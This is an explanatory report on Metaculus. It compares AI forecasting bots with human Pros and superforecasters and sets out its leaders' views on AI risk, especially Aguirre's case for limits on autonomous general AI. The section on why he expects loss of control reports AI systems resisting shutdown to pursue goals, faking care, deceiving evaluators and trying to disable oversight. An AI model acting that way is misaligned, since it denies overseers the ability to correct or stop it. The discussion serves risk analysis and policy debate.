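In autumn 2025 the five best scaffolded bots running GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equated this with about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The figure probably overstates the benefit of scaffolding, because Metaculus chose the five best bots after seeing the results, and some of them were probably lucky. In the spring comparison, newer models may explain part of the outside developers' lead, because they could upgrade during the season while house bots kept the same model. The best house bot was still using GPT-5.1,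 but nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered the survey were using GPT-5.4.

Metaculus's house bots give cleaner evidence on some points. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that used more reasoning, and the version with more reasoning did better every time. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.56 to 11.32. Metaculus also tested DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search setups, and none was clearly best.

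Much of the other advice about building bots rests on surveys of their makers. A survey can show that successful bots had a feature in common, but the feature need not have caused the success. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tested 33 features against the spring results. None had a significant relationship with performance after a correction for the number of tests. Several findings from autumn also became much weaker:

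| Feature | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Limits on extreme probabilities | +0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Explicit calculation of base rates | +0.38 (prize winners only) | +0.02 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, because two of the autumn figures cover only prize winners, but they give little reason to trust any single correlation. In spring, using GPT-5.4 correlated most strongly with performance, at +0.42, and even that may be due to chance.

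### The Metaculus Cup

Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, but they cannot win its prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. Bots held five of the top ten places.

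De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the bots' success, but he called these "exhibition results" and did not treat them as proof of equality. He had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and has since changed his mind. Alexander went further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), writing in November that AI now equals or beats the top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions. For the Cup, he cited a 16 September article in The Economist, which made the weaker claim that AI beat some of the best human forecasters.

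Ranks in the Cup can be misleading because many entrants answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's house bots, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd out of 1,130 people in spring, in the top 3%. But only 54 people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and a rank of 33rd among them is below the middle. A bot can easily answer every question, which helps it because the contest rewards participation as well as accuracy.

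### ForecastBench and its critics

The best-known outside comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on "market questions", which ForecastBench takes from forecasting sites and prediction markets. The benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices, whose history an AI system can quickly look up.

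Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best AI 68.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always says 50% would score 50, so neither score is close to perfect. Harford's main reservation was that the superforecasters had answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems were answering another. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the institute warned that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

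Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* made the same objection more forcefully. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a commercial reason to resist claims of parity, but its complaints are specific. The superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating are central to their usual method. Some of the supposed market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, could be answered from a database. AI systems might also be copying the market prices they see. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

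Copying the market price would be a good strategy on ForecastBench's market questions. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark's market scores, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A high score on those questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement.

Metaculus's tournaments avoid several of these problems. The Pros and bots answer the same questions in the same week, the Pros can confer, and the bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Bots can still look for similar questions on prediction markets. Those that did tended to score higher in spring, but this was another survey correlation that was not statistically significant after correction.

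### The projection for 2027

In May 2026 Metaculus estimated that simple bots, which use one prompt and no elaborate scaffolding, would overtake the Pros around June 2027. The best simple bot then trailed the Pros by about 16 points per question. To get that date, Metaculus extrapolated linearly from the recent rate of improvement, and it warned that progress could speed up or slow down.

Results since then suggest a much earlier date than the projection, but they come from teams of scaffolded bots. The best simple bot ranked 18th among the bots in spring, so the projection could still prove right. In May, Metaculus wrote that the Pros had won every comparison by a large margin, and Good Judgment repeated this in its reply to ForecastBench. The claim was already out of date, because the spring tournament had finished on 15 April, but Metaculus did not publish the analysis showing a gap of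 1.25 points until 2 September.

### How far the results apply

Every question in the Pro comparison resolves within a few months. This allows quick scoring, but it favours questions with recent data and a clear status quo, such as car deliveries or petrol prices. Good Judgment welcomed Metaculus's fresh human baseline but pointed out that this limits the conclusions. A bot that matches the Pros on next month's petrol price may be much worse or better than them at forecasting AGI.

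The human forecasts may also reflect help from AI, since Metaculus acknowledges that people, including Pros, use language models. It cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's accuracy by 24–28%. The contest therefore measures how well skilled people forecast with whatever tools they choose, rather than unaided. If the Pros consult the same models as the bots, the two teams' forecasts should also become more alike. The spring results are consistent with this, as scores varied less than half as much from question to question as in Q2 2025, but the same thing would happen if the bots had simply become better forecasters.

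## What the founders and chief executives have said about AI risk

Aguirre has said much more about AI risk than Metaculus's other leaders. He wants governments to stop companies from building AGI until somebody can show how to control it, while Dempsey and Turan have mostly argued that people need better forecasts. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page now lists Aguirre as president and chief executive, though some biographies still call him executive director. He is also president of Metaculus, so he campaigns on AI while helping to govern a site whose forecasts people cite in the same debate.

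### What Aguirre thinks nobody should build

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued against building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system acts with little human oversight, a general one handles many kinds of task, and an intelligent one, in his sense, performs as well as human experts. He suggested that AGI stand for "autonomous general intelligence".

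Aguirre does not object to powerful AI that lacks at least one of these properties and stays under human control. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely capable but does only one thing. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. He calls controllable systems "Tool AI" and thinks they could provide nearly everything people want from AGI. He accepts that some cures would arrive later but thinks the delay is worth it. In his view, people can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, but they may not be able to recover from building it too early.

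In *AI*, a July 2025 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said autonomy worried him most. He said a system that didn't have to keep coming back for instructions could run 50 times faster than human speed, and nobody could check its work as it ran.

### Why he expects people to lose control

Aguirre argues that developers can train a model to behave as if it cares about people, but have no reliable way to make it care. He compares such a model to a psychopath who knows the rules and follows them when it suits him. He adds that almost any goal is easier to reach with money and power, and harder to reach after being switched off. A system told to reduce pollution might therefore resist being shut down, even though nobody told it to resist. He points to tests in which models deceived their evaluators and tried to disable oversight.

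Aguirre argues that even a willing system would be hard to control if it were much faster than its owner. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff work at 100 times normal speed. For the staff, a daily meeting with the boss would happen about once every 20 working weeks. With superintelligence, he thinks the gap would be more like the one between a fern and General Motors. The fern wouldn't be in control even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted.

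He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. In his summary, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has ways to vary. He writes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact". That claim is too strong, because the law rules out controlling every detail, but people often need to control only a few things, such as whether a machine is running. The harder problem is that a superintelligent system might stop them from doing even that. Aguirre concedes in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and hopes that some very different design could have provable safety properties.

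Losing control of superintelligence would not necessarily mean disaster. On the podcast, Aguirre pointed out that parents keep their children safe without being controlled by them. Superintelligence might likewise treat people well, but it would be making the decisions about their future.

He expects trouble even if AGI stays under control. A country close to building it would threaten all its rivals, who would have a strong reason to steal the technology, sabotage it or go to war.

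### The limits he proposes

Aguirre's plan relies partly on limiting computing power, which he measures in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Governments would cap the training of any model at 10²⁷ FLOP and its running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The training cap was higher than anything companies had used by March 2025, when he estimated that the leading models had taken 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train. He estimated that OpenAI's o3 model would need to run at about the speed cap to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person.

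He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. A chip could require regular permission to keep working. Its response time to a message could also show roughly where it is. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender.

Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of the three properties a system had:

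| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guarantees on risk and control, including an off switch nobody can remove |
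| Over either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The bans would last until countries agreed to raise the cap.

Developers of systems strong in all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they had been careful. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.

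The plan is less absolute than the essay's call to "close the gates" to AGI, because a company could still build AGI below the caps if it could guarantee control of it. Aguirre hopes the liability rules would deter companies from trying until they can do so.

### The objection from rivalry

The most serious objection is that a country that stops will fall behind one that doesn't. Aguirre replies that nobody can win the race, because AGI would take power away from whoever built it. He compares this to the later Cold War. Once American and Soviet leaders understood that a nuclear winter would ruin even an attacker who faced no retaliation, they had a reason to agree to cut their arsenals. Under his plan, which doesn't depend on trust, the United States would pause first but could resume if other countries refused to follow, and controls on chips would make cheating harder.

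This reply will persuade only governments that share Aguirre's doubts that AGI can be controlled. A government that thinks it has a good chance of controlling AGI will still think it is worth racing to build. Another might agree with Aguirre but race anyway because it expects its rival to be reckless.

Aguirre acknowledges that technical progress would also weaken the caps. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most capable models, 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2026 would produce about as much capability as 5 × 10²⁷ did when he published the essay. By 2030 a developer could get the same capability from about 10²⁵ FLOP, only the level at which he wants companies to start reporting. He answers that an international agency could lower the caps, and that even a temporary limit would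 provide more time.

### Aguirre in 2019 and 2026

Aguirre used to divide his attention between AI and other dangers. In NonProphets' *Metaculus (Anthony Aguirre Interview)* (2019), a podcast recorded that March, he and the hosts spent about eight of the first 50 minutes on forecasting the development of AI. They also discussed how to forecast far-off catastrophes, biotechnology, space weather and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

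By 2026 he was asking for immediate action on AI. On 24 September, during a week of speeches on the subject at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, called on every country to do four things:

- License AI companies, and make them guarantee that systems are safe and controllable before developing them and again before releasing them.
- Hold AI companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant.
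- Halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.
- Shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

He said AI companies had "already lost control of their products". The statement is in some ways tougher than the essay, which linked criminal penalties to serious misconduct by executives. He also left out the computing caps and instead named a capability to halt. The last measure partly avoids the problem of rivalry, because a country can close its own market without waiting for a treaty. That matters because, two days earlier, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

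Aguirre has continued to focus on control of AI. The website for *Keep the Future Human* announced a sequel, *Control Inversion*, about why superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it. On 2 December 2026 he appeared in *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, a podcast episode from his institute, the Future of Life Institute.

### Dempsey on risks and opportunities

Dempsey made her main statement on AI in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT. Writing for Metaculus, she called the development of AI one of the most important challenges of the time and said it promised "enormous risks and opportunities". She wanted the new AI forecasting team to help humankind navigate the period by informing decision-makers. She did not say which kinds of AI worried her most or propose limits on any of them.

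### Turan on making forecasts useful

In *Scaling Superforecasting*, a summer 2024 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Turan said Metaculus aimed to bring "epistemic security" to people's view of the future. He didn't define the term, but he described a kind of "Wikipedia about the future", where people share their expectations and reasons and can see who has been right before. The idea is close to Dempsey's "epistemic infrastructure". *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (Frazier and Turan, 2026), a podcast recorded in April, uses that phrase for the means by which a society forms accurate beliefs about the future and updates them quickly enough to govern well.

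Turan considers accuracy only part of the job. He described showing an official in Taiwan a forecast about a Chinese threat to the island's electricity grid. The forecast had jumped from 30% to 40% without explanation, and the official said he could not use it. Turan also knew of a user in Ukraine who wrote that Metaculus's estimates had persuaded them to leave Kyiv for Lviv on 13 February 2022, 11 days before the invasion.

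Consistently Candid's *Deger Turan on all things forecasting*, another podcast from 2024, also covered reducing existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival. The method Turan described on The Cognitive Revolution applies to risks of any size. A funder with $50 million to spend on reducing AI risks, for example, could ask forecasters to estimate what would happen with and without each project, then back those that seemed to make the most difference. Where groups of forecasters kept disagreeing, Metaculus could look for a short-term question that would show which group understood the situation better. Turan wanted to host small versions of the site for this purpose, each devoted to one goal. He thought practising on nearer problems, such as homelessness in San Francisco, would teach forecasters how to help with larger ones.

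One weakness of the method is that Metaculus can score only one forecast in each pair. If the funder backs a project, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. The method also helps people coordinate only if they already want roughly the same outcome. Two governments could agree on the probability of losing control of AI and still disagree about whether the risk was worth taking.

Turan expected bots to be most useful alongside people. He said that a bot in the hands of a human team would "just kill it", but admitted he had no data for this. The bot tournaments don't test this, because the bots in them work alone. He also noticed that bots contradicted themselves. They gave a 65% chance that the number of measles cases would fall between 200 and 300, but he said their answers to related questions implied 5%. He suggested having language models build explicit mathematical models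 that people could inspect, which he thought would make AI safer as well as better at forecasting. He did not want a future in which AI made the forecasts while people just watched.

On jobs, Turan has mainly presented the work of Metaculus's forecasters, whose estimates may differ from his own. In April 2026 they thought overall employment might fall by 2035, contrary to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. They expected more pressure on people starting their careers, and they expected companies to produce more with fewer staff. They also thought wages might rise as jobs disappeared. Average wages can rise even if nobody gets a raise. If five people earn $40,000 and five earn $100,000, the average is $70,000, but it rises to about $83,000 if three of the lower-paid workers lose their jobs.

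### Laughlin and Wainwright

Laughlin and Wainwright appear to have said little in public about AI risk. Laughlin's best-known argument for crowd forecasting, from 2020, was about epidemics. Wainwright's LLMpeople entry describes him as an AI safety researcher and links him to OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback.

In June 2024, Wainwright signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories warned of dangers including human extinction. They asked companies to let employees criticise them and report risks without retaliation, but did not ask for limits on what the companies build.

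### Can Metaculus be independent of Aguirre's campaign?

Aguirre has a conflict of interest, whether or not he has ever acted on it. His campaign is more persuasive if AGI seems close, and he has a senior role at Metaculus, which publishes some of the best-known forecasts of when it will arrive. Turan thinks the AGI questions probably changed which ideas about AI people take seriously, so any bias in those questions would matter.

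Public criteria, open forecasting, accuracy scores and published code make it hard for Aguirre to influence the forecasts themselves. They offer less protection on the AGI questions, where forecasts may not be scored for decades and a few dozen recent ones can move the median. If many of the campaign's supporters submitted forecasts, they could shift the median without breaking any rules.

Outsiders also can't use the code to check how Metaculus chooses its questions. Turan said that staff "heavily editorialize" the questions users submit. They do this to keep standards high, but it gives them influence over which aspects of AI get forecasts.

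Critics on Manifold have objected to the tests in the AGI questions, but their objections are not evidence that Aguirre interfered. The forecasts also did not move in his favour in the year after he published his essay, when the median date for strong AGI moved later by about three years. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts are independent of him, because other news could have outweighed any influence he had.

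Metaculus has also resolved a question against a cause one of its founders supported. *Will OpenAI publicly commit to the following "right to warn" principles* was about the letter Wainwright had signed, and all four parts resolved as No at the end of June 2024. The Community Prediction scored 92.5 out of a possible 100, equivalent to giving the correct answers a probability of about 95%. But the answers were easy to check, so the case shows little about how Metaculus would handle a disputed question.

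Aguirre's use of the forecasts is a clearer problem. In his essay he cited the Metaculus AGI questions as evidence that AGI might be only a few years away, without mentioning that he had co-founded the site. He attributed the figures to "expert predictors with proven track-records", but the Community Prediction also includes people with no such record. The questions also set a lower bar than his own definition of full AGI, which requires a system to match top human experts at essentially every cognitive task. He added "by some definition", but a reader could easily take the dates as forecasts of the technology he wants to stop.

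His most direct power is over the weak AGI question, because he would sit on the three-person panel that settles any dispute and choose the other two members. Declaring that AGI had arrived would help his campaign. Metaculus could instead appoint a panel in advance, as it does for some of its most important questions, and choose people who aren't involved in the campaign.
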